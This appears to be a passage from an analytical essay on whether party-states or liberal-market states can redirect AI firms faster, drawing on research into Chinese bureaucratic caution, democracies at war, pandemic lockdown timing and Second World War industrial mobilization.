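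Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, warned of the danger of famine at a leadership meeting in July 1959, but Mao Zedong and his followers were unwilling to believe reports of low production. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960. Meng and colleagues also blame weak state capacity. China had poor roads, few rural telephones and too few officials, and a purge in 1957 had removed many who could do statistical work. China's government now has far better communications, so the famine is a poor guide to how long it would take to notice a problem today, though leaders could still disbelieve an unwelcome report.

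### Officials who avoid risk

Bad information mainly delays recognition of a problem, while cautious officials can also delay compliance and delivery. Wang's *Frightened Mandarins* measured this caution during Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign. Between 2013 and 2017, Chinese provinces carried out 2,905 inspections of lower-level governments. Wang matched these with more than 545,000 plots of land that local officials proposed for auction, a routine task that raises revenue and makes room for new building.

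In the month after an inspection, the area of land that officials proposed fell by about 15 per cent. When Wang compared inspected counties with others that had the same inspection history, the fall was 25 to 40 per cent. The median inspection lasted 39 days, but the effect lasted more than four months. Wang found little sign that the drop came from fewer corrupt deals. Honest officials often skip slow formal procedures to get work done, and inspectors could punish them for that too. A saying among officials advised doing less work, or none, to avoid mistakes.

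Proposing land for auction takes initiative, and ignoring a direct order from Beijing is much riskier for an official than proposing fewer plots. The study therefore suggests that fear makes officials slower to act unprompted, but not necessarily slower to obey. The loss of initiative may not matter much in a crisis with clear orders. In a race, however, a government needs people to suggest projects that might fail, which frightened officials are least likely to do.

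From 2018, a single major workplace accident disqualified a Chinese official from promotion. *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarizes a newer study of this reform by Chen, He, Liu and Zhou. Before the reform, officials worked harder on other tasks after an accident to save their careers. Under the new rule, they stopped making an effort on those tasks. But major accidents fell from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022, and the centre credits the reform with reducing them. It seems that a party-state can get officials to concentrate on one goal it can measure, at some expense to everything else.

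Official caution also varies within China. *Does Anti-Corruption Enforcement Trigger Bureaucratic Slack in China?* (Tu, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) used data from 2011 to 2016 and found that anti-corruption drives led to slack in cities that had not reformed their administrative approval systems. This supports the view that differences between institutions within the same regime matter.

The problem has not gone away. In April 2026 the party newspaper People's Daily criticized local officials for referring every decision upward to avoid responsibility, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA, 2026). Two months later, a magazine affiliated with China's state news agency described officials stuck in paperwork and "scripted meetings", according to The Star's *More red tape, less progress* (2026). These articles show that the party knows about the problem and is willing to discuss it in public,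 though they don't measure any delay.

### Substitutes for open information

Chinese leaders have ways to check what their subordinates tell them. Export sales, for example, test a firm's products in a way that local officials cannot easily fake. The state can also punish false reporting. In *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, Nian found that a 2009 reform that did this reduced the manipulation of growth figures by an amount equal to 5 per cent of reported growth. Local officials also put more effort into development, apparently because they could no longer get the same credit by inventing numbers. This contrasts with Wang's result, since here the threat of punishment made officials more active.

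Online complaint is another substitute. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) reviews research showing that Chinese censors leave much criticism of the government online and concentrate on removing posts that could lead to collective action. This lets the central government learn about local failures while making protest harder to organize. *Haste or Waste?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identified 2,330 unfinished housing projects from complaints on a central government website. Families can see that their flats are unfinished, but few citizens could tell that an AI laboratory had exaggerated its results, and the laboratory's engineers would be taking a risk if they posted about it.

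Democracies also distort growth figures, although Martinez finds that autocracies exaggerate more. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) uses night-time lights to study democratic governments, and finds that overstating growth by about 1 per cent goes with a 0.5 per cent rise in the share of voters who intend to support the incumbent, so elected leaders also have something to gain from false figures.

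A government may also fail to act on a warning that circulates freely. Stasavage notes that American voters reward politicians for disaster relief, but that there is no evidence that they reward spending on prevention. In 1976, President Gerald Ford tried to vaccinate the whole country against a new influenza, and faced ridicule when the virus turned out to be mild. A president who took over computing capacity to prevent an AI-enabled attack might face similar ridicule if the attack never came.

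Partisanship makes this worse when voters judge a warning by who gives it. Lobbying is a particular problem for AI, because the firms that know most about a model's abilities also have a financial stake in what officials believe about those abilities. Litigation can delay an order and, less obviously, the prospect of a lawsuit can lead a firm's lawyers to discourage engineers from putting doubts in writing. It is hard to say how many days any of this adds.

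### From grain and land to AI

The evidence that autocracies publish less reliable figures is fairly strong, and so is the evidence that punishment can make Chinese officials passive. Research on legislation, including labour laws in Europe, supports Tsebelis's theory. But none of these studies timed a government's dealings with an AI firm, so it is an inference that these mechanisms would delay the delivery of an AI system by weeks, or cancel out the time a party-state saves by giving orders.

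The opposite claim is no better supported. Enow writes that China's government could decide on a Monday to add a new AI model to its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday, but gives no example of this happening. In 2021, Karpa and colleagues expected that censorship would hold back Chinese AI research and that surveillance data would help it, but they left open which effect would be larger.

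Some facts about AI are also harder to misreport than the size of a harvest. Anyone with access to a model can test it on new problems, so a minister can check a laboratory's claims within days without going through five levels of officials. A chip factory's defect rate, a hidden security flaw or a secret military model is harder to check because outsiders cannot run the test. False reports are therefore likely to delay a party-state more in chipmaking and secret projects than in work on models that firms have already released.

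## Cross-country statistics on regime type, war and pandemic response

A comparison of many countries might show whether fear and false reports slow party-states down, or whether vetoes and lawsuits slow liberal-market states down, but no dataset records how quickly governments redirect firms. Political scientists have instead compared which wars states won and when they imposed COVID-19 restrictions.

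### Do democracies win more wars?

Lake (1992), in *Powerful Pacifists*, found that democracies usually beat autocracies in war. The sample was every war since 1815 on a standard list in which a clear democracy took part. Lake's explanation is that autocratic states take more from their societies for their own benefit, which leaves those societies poorer and makes conquest more attractive to their rulers.

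Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, studied a larger set of wars, using 197 observations, each recording how one state fared in one war. They concluded that democracies had won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815 and had almost never lost one they started. They attribute this to elected leaders, who start only wars they expect to win because they fear voters will punish them for a defeat, and to soldiers from democracies, who show more initiative in battle. They also tested whether democracies win because they get more resources out of their economies, which is the part of their work closest to mobilization. They found no democratic advantage there and rejected that explanation.

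The first of their two reasons is a selection effect. States choose which wars to start, so the wars in the data are not a fair sample. Suppose two states mobilize equally well and each has ten chances to start a war, with a 90 per cent chance of winning each of five wars and a 30 per cent chance of winning each of the other five. A cautious state starts only the five easy wars and wins 90 per cent of them on average, while a reckless state starts all ten and wins 60 per cent. Now suppose the cautious state mobilizes worse than its rival, so that its chance of winning each war is ten percentage points lower. It still wins 80 per cent of the wars it starts, so ranking the two states by the share of wars they won would put the worse mobilizer first.

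Wars that democracies did not start partly test whether democracies win because their leaders choose winnable wars. In Reiter and Stam's fullest model, democracy helps states that were attacked almost as much as it helps attackers (the coefficients are 0.064 and 0.068), so their leaders' choices probably don't explain the whole advantage. But attackers also choose their wars, and an autocrat who wants to win will avoid the strongest democracies, so the remaining cases will make democracies look weaker than they are. Reed and Clark (2000), in *War Initiators and War Winners*, argue that choosing wars well and fighting them well may both matter, and that a statistical model needs to include both.

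### The dispute over the cases

Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, reexamined the list of wars and argued that most are unfair tests. In some, one side was more than twice as strong as the other or had far more at stake. In others, a democracy was on the winning side but an undemocratic ally did most of the fighting.

Lake's method counts the Second World War as one democratic victory, while Desch splits it into three wars. In the first, in 1940, Germany quickly defeated a group of democracies about as strong as itself. In the European war that followed, the Soviet Union faced roughly 85 per cent of the German army for most of the fighting. In the Pacific, the Allies made 13 times as much iron and steel as Japan, so their victory is weak evidence that democracy helped them win.

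Desch's counts, using updated versions of the same data, were:

| Wars counted | Number | Won by the democratic or more democratic side |
|---|---|---|
| All wars with a clear democracy, without draws | 28 | 23 (82%) |
| All wars between a more and a less democratic side, without draws | 51 | 36 (71%) |
| "Fair fights" between a more and a less democratic side | 21 | 12 (57%) |
| "Fair fights" with a clear democracy | 9 | 6 (67%) |

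Twenty-one wars are too few to support Desch's conclusion that regime type hardly matters. The more democratic side won 12 of them, which is reasonably consistent with either a 50 per cent or a 71 per cent chance of winning each war. It would win 12 or more about a third of the time if its chance were 50 per cent, and 12 or fewer about 13 per cent of the time if its chance were 71 per cent.

Desch's regression has the same weakness. Democracy has a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would seldom produce) across all 197 observations, but not across the 34 that Desch considers fair tests. Yet the estimated coefficient barely changes, from 0.0359 to 0.0364. In both cases, moving from the bottom of the democracy scale to the top raises a state's chance of victory by about 27 percentage points. The effect loses significance because the margin of error more than doubles with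 the much smaller sample. Reiter and Stam objected to the cut in cases, and Desch (2003) replied to them in a piece also titled *Democracy and Victory*.

Two of Desch's other arguments are harder to answer. First, Britain, Israel and the United States supply about 56 per cent of the observations for the most democratic states and 75 per cent of those states' victories, so anything unusual about these three countries could be mistaken for an effect of democracy. Second, wealth, education and a safe location make a country more likely both to become a democracy and to win wars. By Desch's count, Britain has won about 81 per cent of its wars since 1648, though for long stretches of that period it was not yet a democracy. France, which is less protected from its neighbours, has won 58 per cent.

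Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, criticized how scholars had coded war outcomes. When draws are counted as a possible outcome, democracies' advantage in winning wars is no longer statistically significant, whether they attacked or were attacked. Downes also examined how electoral politics pushed President Lyndon Johnson to escalate the war in Vietnam. Officials knew that escalation would probably bring a long and costly stalemate, but Johnson feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and wreck his domestic programme.

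Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, replied that Vietnam may be an exception, and quoted Downes's statement that such cases need not be common. Reiter also defended judging a war by whether an army achieved its military goals. Critics wanted to downgrade some Israeli victories because they brought no lasting benefit, but the same standard would make Germany's conquests of 1940 and Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 count as defeats. This is a good reply to recoding wars by long-term benefit, but it doesn't answer Downes's point about draws, which Reiter and Stam took up in a separate article.

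The dispute matters less for mobilization, on which the two camps agree. Desch cites a study by Jacek Kugler and William Domke, who found that politically capable governments can draw vast resources from society in wartime and that regime type does not determine how much. Reiter and Stam, who argue that democracies have an advantage in war, don't attribute it to extracting more resources either. They also report that very democratic and very autocratic states both win more often than states in between. Desch suspects that this comes from having a settled regime of either kind. If so, established party-states and established liberal-market states would both have the advantage.

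### Who restricted first in the pandemic?

Governments did not choose to face COVID-19, so leaders could not raise their success rates by picking an easy crisis. The virus reached most countries within a few months, and a team at Oxford University recorded their restrictions day by day.

Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, examined how far Covid-19 had spread when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, imposed compulsory lockdowns and shut workplaces. Democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and the most solid democracies were especially slow, but many democracies took the same measures once the danger became severe enough. Cheibub and colleagues could not explain why democracies differed so much from one another. That is a serious gap, because knowing that a country is a democracy is not much use for predicting what its government will do when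 some democracies act quickly and others slowly.

Governments also copied each other. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, found that among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, those with stronger democratic institutions were slower to act but more sensitive to what other countries did. The sample contains no party-state, so the comparison is between stronger and weaker democracies. Copying also reduces the number of independent observations. If 20 governments close their schools because Italy did, their decisions are closer to one independent observation than to 20.

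*Disease and democracy* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2023) compares lockdown rules with changes in travel in more than 130 countries. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but there was no evidence that they reduced travel more. In the 2020 version, which covered 111 countries, autocracies tightened their rules about 17 per cent more than democracies did as infections rose. A 10 per cent increase in strictness went with a fall in travel of about 5 per cent in general, but only about 4 per cent in autocracies, or 0.8 times as much. Multiplying 1.17 by 0.8 gives 0.94, so for the same rise in infections, autocracies reduced travel slightly less despite their stricter rules.

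Faster decisions seem to have given an advantage that weak compliance then cancelled, but the evidence on compliance is thin. The travel data came from people who let Google record their location, and Google published none for China. In a VoxEU article, the researchers warned that the correlations are not causal. Mauro Guillén, a management professor, looked at social distancing over 60 days and found no difference in compliance between democracies and dictatorships, according to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of his working paper.

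There is also a problem with the clock. Piazza and Stronko, in *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus*, found that regime type made no difference to how strict the rules became, but that authoritarian states reached their strictest rules sooner after their first reported case. A government that hides its first cases shortens this interval. Here is an invented example, counting from the real start of each outbreak:

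| | First case reported | Lockdown begins | Measured delay | True delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | Day 20 | Day 30 | 10 days | 30 days |
| Democracy | Day 5 | Day 25 | 20 days | 25 days |

The autocracy appears twice as fast on this measure, even though the democracy locked down five days earlier. If autocracies tend to conceal a threat and then act decisively, as Stasavage argued in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats*, the measure counts only the time they take to act and omits the time they spend concealing the threat.

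Counting from a fixed date avoids the problem, and the difference between regimes then nearly disappears. A later analysis of 186 countries counted the days from 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a global emergency, until governments adopted eight kinds of restriction and three kinds of economic support. After adjustment for income, government effectiveness, the size of the outbreak and other factors, less democratic governments were generally no quicker to impose restrictions and no slower to provide economic support. This conclusion held across 3,696 models that varied the definition of a regime, the way time was counted and the factors adjusted for. Before adjustment, authoritarian governments had looked clearly slower to approve stimulus packages, which suggests that some differences earlier studies attributed to regime type were due to wealth or administration.

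### Death counts and state capacity

Some researchers used deaths to judge whether a response came in time. Cepaluni and co-authors, writing on the website Transforming Society, report that across 106 countries in the first 100 days of the pandemic, more democratic countries had more deaths per head, and had them sooner. But the death counts came from governments. Martinez's satellite data suggest that autocracies overstate their economic growth, and they have similar reasons to understate an epidemic.

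Excess mortality avoids much of this problem by comparing all deaths in a period with the number expected in normal times. The World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, against 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. For Russia the estimate was roughly 1.1 million, more than three times the official count. For India, which holds competitive elections, it was about 4.7 million, nearly ten times the official count, though India's government disputed the method. The corrected figures therefore weaken the case for an autocratic advantage, but they don't show a clear democratic one. Many countries undercount deaths because they lack the state capacity to register them properly.

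Studies that measure state capacity directly have similar results. *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* related deaths to many features of politics and society, using the lasso, a statistical method that selects the most useful control variables from a long list. Effective government and public trust were associated with fewer deaths. State capacity appeared to matter more than whether governments answer to their citizens. These results date from early in the pandemic, and the researchers warned that the patterns might change.

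Guillén's evidence goes back further and covers epidemics in 146 countries since the 1990s. Countries with more capable governments had fewer epidemics, and fewer cases and deaths when one occurred. Democracy made comparatively little difference. Guillén contrasts South Korea and Taiwan, which had learned from earlier outbreaks, with Italy and Spain, whose response was disorganized. All four are democracies, so regime type can't explain the difference.

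Capacity is hard to separate from regime type, however. Researchers usually measure capacity with expert ratings of how effective a government is, or with a crude proxy such as the share of the workforce in the armed forces, which Chen and colleagues used. Ratings can reflect a country's reputation or wealth. A regime may also create its own capacity. If decades of party rule gave China an administration that reaches every neighbourhood, comparing China only with equally capable democracies leaves out part of what party rule contributed. The same is true of a democracy whose free press exposed bad officials and improved its civil service. The statistics can show that two equally capable governments act at similar speeds, but not which type of regime is more likely to build a capable government.

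### From wars and lockdowns to AI firms

In research on both war and the pandemic, large differences between regimes tend to shrink or become uncertain when researchers compare similar cases. Power, wealth and geography explain more than regime type does in war, and state capacity explains more in the pandemic. The remaining differences are mostly in what states decide, such as which wars to start and when to restrict movement. There is little evidence that either type of regime carries out its decisions better.

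That is a reason, though not a strong one, to expect regime type to have a modest effect on how fast governments mobilize AI firms. Winning a war depends on allies, terrain and the enemy's mistakes as well as on industry. A state that converts its factories in three months will probably be recorded as a loser if it then attacks a country ten times its size, and a rich state that takes two years to get organized may still win.

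Lockdowns are also a poor guide to how fast states can mobilize firms, because most were orders to stop activity. The Oxford data record each rule whether or not anyone obeyed it, and no lockdown study measures how long firms take to deliver something that works. Economic support is a slightly better guide because it involved paying firms, but governments mostly paid them to survive and keep their staff rather than to make something new.

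The categories are also broad. The autocracies in these samples include Burundi and Saudi Arabia as well as China, and few of them have a significant AI industry. An average across them is weak evidence about a party-state with several leading AI developers.

Selection can also distort a government's record of dealing with firms. Suppose two ministries have the same power over the same companies. One sounds firms out privately and issues only the ten orders they are willing to accept, all of which succeed within a week. The other issues those ten and ten more that firms dislike, and half of the second group end up in court or are quietly delayed. The first ministry has a success rate of 100 per cent and the second only 75 per cent, although the second had five more orders carried out.

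## War production in the Second World War

Most lockdown rules required firms to stop work, but in the Second World War both authoritarian and liberal-market governments had to get firms to make things they had never made before. Economists later assembled comparable annual figures on war production. A common view is that government command of industry won the war. The centrally planned Soviet Union made more weapons than Germany for most of the war, and from 1942 even the American government told factories what to make.

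*The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998) estimates the share of national output that each great power spent on the war. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988) reprints estimates of munitions output by Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the US War Production Board. Each cell below gives the share of output spent on the war, followed by munitions output in billions of dollars at 1944 American prices.

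| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2%; 1.5 | 11%; 4.5 | 31%; 20 | 42%; 38 | 42%; 42 |
| Britain | 44%; 3.5 | 53%; 6.5 | 52%; 9 | 55%; 11 | 53%; 11 |
| Soviet Union | 17%; 5 | 28%; 8.5 | 61%; 11.5 | 61%; 14 | 53%; 16 |
| Germany | 40%; 6 | 52%; 6 | 64%; 8.5 | 70%; 13.5 | about 75%; 17 |
| Japan | 22%; 1 | 27%; 2 | 33%; 3 | 43%; 4.5 | 76%; 6 |

One measure of speed is the largest rise in the war's share of output over any two years. It was 44 percentage points in the Soviet Union, 43 in Japan (but only in 1942–44, when the war was going badly), 38 in Britain, 31 or 32 in the United States, 29 in Germany and 15 in Italy. The four authoritarian states average 33 points and the two liberal-market states 35. Six countries are too few to settle the question, but the spread among the authoritarian states is far larger than the gap between the two groups.

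The military share of output also rises when the rest of the economy shrinks. Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov similarly argue in *That is why Mark Harrison is “right and wrong”* that lost GDP often explains a rising military share. Soviet output fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942. Measured as a percentage of 1940 output, Soviet war spending rose by only about 23 points. The same calculation gives about 43 points for the United States in 1941–43 and 49 for Britain in 1939–41, although net imports supplied roughly a quarter of Britain's war effort in 1941. This comparison is unfair to the Soviet government, however, because much of the lost output came from land that the German army had occupied.

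### The American car industry

The conversion of American car plants to war production shows what slowed mobilization. War began in Europe in September 1939, but the US government saw an urgent need for arms only when Germany invaded France in May 1940. President Franklin Roosevelt then set a goal of 50,000 aircraft. According to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), two leading economists calculated that the country lacked the capacity to meet it.

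The decision to convert the car industry took another 20 months. In December 1940, the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using idle capacity in car plants to build 500 planes a day. The companies replied that few of their machine tools were suitable. They also had plenty of customers, and made about 3.8 million cars in 1941. Officials ordered gradual cuts that summer but did not order an end to production until 20 January 1942, six weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that barely 5 per cent of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by December 1941.

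The companies complied in about three weeks, and the last civilian cars left the lines around 10 February. But this was an order to stop production, and the companies had been slow to volunteer for war work before it. Their reluctance therefore explains some of the 20 months, along with the government's indecision.

Delivery times varied. Chrysler signed a contract for a new tank plant in August 1940 and finished its first tank in April 1941. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941, completed its first bomber in September 1942, and had made only 56 by the end of that year. In 1944 the plant was making nearly one bomber an hour. Field dates the peak of the country's economic mobilization to November 1943.

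That peak came 42 months after May 1940. The government took 20 of those months to decide, and firms took 21 to reach the peak after they stopped making cars. If firms had obeyed the January order instantly, they would have saved three weeks, while a decision in the summer of 1940 might have saved more than a year. This supports the view that open politics delays decisions, but Britain, also a liberal-market state, acted earlier. It had been paying car firms to run new aircraft factories since 1936 because it was within range of German bombers.

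### From priority ratings to allotments

In 1940 and 1941, American officials tried to speed up war orders with priority ratings like those now issued under the Defense Production Act, but they didn't limit how many orders could receive them. The armed services gave top ratings to so many orders that a top rating soon did little to speed up an order, and officials had to create higher ones.

An invented example shows why this slowed production. Each tank needs 10 tons of steel for its hull and 5 for its turret and engine. The army orders 15 tanks, which need 225 tons in all, but mills can supply only 150. Every order has the top rating, and the hull makers order first. They use all 150 tons to make 15 hulls, so the army gets no tanks.

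Materials were short partly because the government had ordered more than the economy could produce. By mid-1942, according to Harrison, it had issued war contracts worth more than the country's entire output in 1941. Economists at the War Production Board, including Simon Kuznets, warned that the 1943 programme was impossible. The army's supply chief wanted their report hidden, but they took it to the board anyway. Within a few months the warning had reached the military chiefs, who cut the programme from about $93 billion to $80 billion.

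The Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942, dealt with the problem by allotting quantities of steel, copper and aluminium. The army, navy and other agencies stated how much of each metal their programmes needed. The board divided the expected supply among them, and each agency had to cut its programme to fit its share. The agencies then passed their allotments to contractors, who passed shares to their own suppliers. In the tank example, the army would get 150 tons, order 10 tanks and receive all 10.

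The plan began in the spring of 1943, more than a year after Pearl Harbor. It supports Weitzman's case for ordering quantities when factories depend on scarce parts, but only if officials keep total orders within the supply. Harrison reports that American war agencies took 18 months to divide their work coherently. The Soviet government also took 18 months to build a fully coordinated war economy, although it already had central planning.

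### Who paid for the factories

American firms had reason to fear that new defence plants would stand empty after the war. In the summer of 1940, several held back from signing contracts until Congress changed the tax law in October to let firms write off the cost of such plants over five years. The government also created the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for factories, kept ownership and leased them to private operators. Firms therefore supplied managers and engineers without risking much capital.

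By Field's figures, American government-owned plant and equipment equalled about 8 per cent of the stock that private manufacturers owned in 1941, and 50 per cent in 1944. Government ownership solved the commitment problem because the state put its own money in first.

Most aircraft contracts repaid a firm's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each plane. They were quick to sign because nobody had to estimate the cost of a new bomber beforehand, but they gave firms little direct reason to economize. The law limited mark-ups to 4 per cent by the end of the war, and Ilzetzki reports that most aircraft makers had lower profit margins during the war than before or after it.

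The US government also used force, sending soldiers to take over an aircraft plant in California in June 1941 to end a strike. But the United States was the only major Ally that never directed industrial workers to particular jobs.

### Did pressure make factories more productive?

Economists disagree about whether the rush made American factories more productive. Ilzetzki used monthly reports from aircraft plants, which recorded the hours spent on individual planes. The government tended to order from plants it expected to do well, so a simple comparison would mistake productivity the plants already had for an effect of the orders. To avoid this, Ilzetzki used changes in demand that came from military strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers, demand rose at bomber plants regardless of how productive they had been.

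A 1 per cent rise in demand increased aircraft output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year. The gains were 60 to 100 per cent larger in plants that started closer to capacity. Those plants moved from near-handmade work to production lines, subcontracted more work, and limited absenteeism better. Across the industry, labour and floor space grew roughly 2.5-fold while the number of aircraft grew 3.5-fold. But these were standard aircraft, which often had to be modified at military centres before combat.

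Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds the opposite for manufacturing as a whole. Total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944. Factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products, shortages interrupted work, and managers hoarded materials.

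These losses depend partly on how economists value new weapons. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If a plant switched to B-29s and spent the same money, its output stayed level if each was worth three B-24s, but fell by a third if each was worth only two. Market prices could not show which value was right, and wartime statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field admits that the estimates for individual war years are less certain than the estimate of a 1.4 per cent annual fall over 1941–48. The economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical of Field's case.

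Both accounts could be right. Ilzetzki compares aircraft plants in the same month, so a shortage that hurt all plants equally would not affect the estimate. Workers can also get faster at building each model while the economy loses time whenever plants change models. This suggests that pressure from a government in a hurry works best on plants that already make what it needs, and that changing products causes delays.

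### German firms could often refuse

Nazi Germany is a closer parallel than the Soviet Union to a party-state dealing with AI firms. One party ruled each country, but most German industry was private, while Soviet factories belonged to the state. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that German firms kept ample freedom to choose their investments despite rationing and licences. The state generally respected freedom of contract, even in war-related projects, and let firms choose among several kinds of contract.

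The German state had to compensate firms for risk because many of its projects made no commercial sense. Synthetic petrol, for example, cost far more than imported oil, so a plant could become worthless once trade returned to normal. In December 1933, the government guaranteed the chemical company IG Farben a price and a buyer for ten years. In other projects, a firm that expected a product to sell in peacetime could take a subsidy and keep more of the profit, while a firm with more doubts could lease a state-built plant.

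Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, objects that this account leaves out companies' fear of the regime. The regime forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers in 1933. In 1934, it compelled companies to fund Brabag, another synthetic-fuel producer, so it used both generous contracts and compulsion in the same industry. In 1937, Hermann Göring, who ran Germany's economic plan for war, took iron-ore fields from steel companies after threatening their leaders with prosecution for sabotage. In Hayes's view, the regime used force less often after 1938 because its earlier actions had already intimidated companies.

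Hayes also points to projects that firms wanted but the state blocked. Companies built up large reserves partly because officials controlled the materials, machinery and labour needed to invest elsewhere. So a firm could refuse a contract but still have few other uses for its money.

The two accounts differ more on why firms agreed than on what the state did. Hayes accepts that the regime preferred inducements, and writes that it "both bridled and spurred the profit motive". The regime needed the firms' expertise, which it couldn't obtain simply by seizing a plant. In 1939 it appointed a commissioner with power over coal output, who proved incompetent and lost the job two years later. So even a dictatorship that could confiscate a company usually had to negotiate with it, though the threat of confiscation probably shortened the negotiations.

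### The "armaments miracle"

Albert Speer became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942, and the official index of weapons output had more than tripled by July 1944. Speer cut the number of weapon types, made firms share know-how, and replaced contracts that rewarded high costs. Many historians attributed the increase to these reforms and saw it as a miracle of organization.

Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, found several faults in the index. Speer's staff used two months of unusually low output as the baseline, which made later growth look larger. They also counted repaired equipment and weapons made in occupied countries. An often-cited table shows output tripling while the workforce inside Germany grew by 30 per cent, which implies that output per worker rose about 2.3-fold. If, say, a sixth of the final output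 came from abroad or from repairs, output per worker in Germany would have risen about 1.9-fold.

Audits of seven German aircraft producers, which made up about half of the industry, show that the important changes came before the war. In 1937, the government introduced fixed-price contracts for aircraft, and in 1938 it told producers to concentrate on a few types. It also gave Junkers authority to direct the other companies building its Ju 88 bomber. Junkers allocated labour and raw materials among them and shared its designs and methods. The companies had built about 14,000 of the bombers by 1944.

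The contracts matter because they determine whether a firm gains from saving money. Suppose a plane costs 100 to build and the firm finds a way to make it for 80:

- With costs repaid plus 5 per cent, its profit falls from 5 to 4.
- With costs repaid plus a fixed fee of 5, its profit stays at 5.
- With a fixed price of 105, its profit rises from 5 to 25.

A fixed price works only if officials can estimate the cost, which is easier for the thousandth bomber than for the first.

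Productivity in these firms rose mainly before 1942, as workers gained experience. Later growth came largely from more machines and workers. By then, German industry as a whole was using millions of foreign forced labourers, as well as concentration-camp prisoners. *Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2009) again concludes that aircraft output grew much more continuously than the official index suggests. Aircraft made up about 40 per cent of German armaments, and other industries kept the old contracts until 1942, so Speer's reforms may have mattered more for tanks and ammunition. Most of the apparent speed in aircraft production came from decisions made four or five years earlier.

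### Moving the Soviet factories

Joseph Stalin did not believe repeated warnings of a German attack, and the invasion of June 1941 caught the Soviet army unprepared. The economic response was much faster. Two days after the invasion, the government set up a council to organize evacuation. By the official count, workers and railwaymen moved more than 1,500 factories east by the end of the year. Tank builders from Kharkov, in Ukraine, left in the autumn and were assembling tanks in the Urals by December.

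Stalin gave individual leaders sweeping powers over tanks, aircraft or railways, but much of the work began without orders from Moscow. Harrison writes that people knew what to do, and that local officials and managers carried out much of the evacuation on their own initiative. They could do so partly because the country had been preparing for years, and many civilian factories already had defence orders and a plan for converting to war production.

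Rule by decree saved the arms plants but threw the rest of the economy into chaos. By the end of 1941 there were severe shortages of steel, coal, electricity, transport and food, which soon threatened arms production too. The government restored a working balance only late in 1942, when it put a single office in charge of economic priorities.

The speed of Soviet mobilization caused hardship for civilians. Harrison's figures imply that output for all non-military purposes fell by about 70 per cent between 1940 and 1942. The population under Soviet control fell by roughly a third, so such output per person fell by about half. A decree of December 1941 made leaving a defence plant without permission a form of desertion, punishable by years in prison. In the industrial towns of the Urals, hunger and related diseases killed many people in 1942 and 1943.

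### Did command win?

The Soviet Union and Germany were both dictatorships with similar prewar resources, but in 1942 the Soviet Union made about 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns and Germany about 6,200. By then the Soviet economy was only two-thirds the size of Germany's. Harrison's *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* attributes the Soviet lead to mass production. Soviet and American factories made long runs of a few standard designs, while German firms used craft methods and frequently improved their designs until 1942–43. A party-state and a liberal-market state therefore both used the most productive method.

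Britain, with a smaller economy, made more combat aircraft than Germany in both 1940 and 1941, though Germany had a much larger army to equip. Lord Beaverbrook, Britain's minister of aircraft production, became famous for ignoring committees and demanding results. Harrison cites research suggesting that factories and designs from Beaverbrook's predecessors' time may have contributed more to output than his methods did, and that those methods disrupted other industries.

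Greater resources explain much of the American performance. In 1942 the United States spent about 31 per cent of its output on the war and Germany 64 per cent, but the American economy was three times as large, so it still spent over 40 per cent more. No enemy bombed American factories or cut off their oil. Allied bombing and blockade limited production in Germany and Japan, and nobody can say exactly how much the two countries would have made otherwise. Japan had tight central controls but lost the imports its factories needed.

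Rich countries also had an advantage in war production because they had better transport and administration, and more food to spare. The economies of poor countries under heavy attack tended to collapse, because factories making weapons had little to sell to farmers, who then stopped sending food to the towns. Russia's economy had collapsed in this way during the First World War.

The Soviet Union is the exception and provides the best evidence for command. Harrison thinks that coercion, leadership, national feeling, planning and compulsory food deliveries held the economy together, with help from Allied supplies and the country's size. A government without such powers might have been unable to feed its towns. This shows that command can keep a poor, invaded country producing, but not that it gets weapons from private firms sooner. Harrison concludes that keeping an economy connected under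 stress mattered more than detailed controls.

The countries also had different amounts of time to prepare. Germany had been rearming since 1933, and in 1940, before it was at war with Germany, the Soviet Union spent 17 per cent of its output on defence, compared with 2 per cent in the United States. A party-state may find it easier to impose such costs in peacetime. However, Japan's rulers raised the share of output spent on the war by only five percentage points between 1939 and 1941, and Italy's military effort was weak throughout.

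### From aircraft to AI firms

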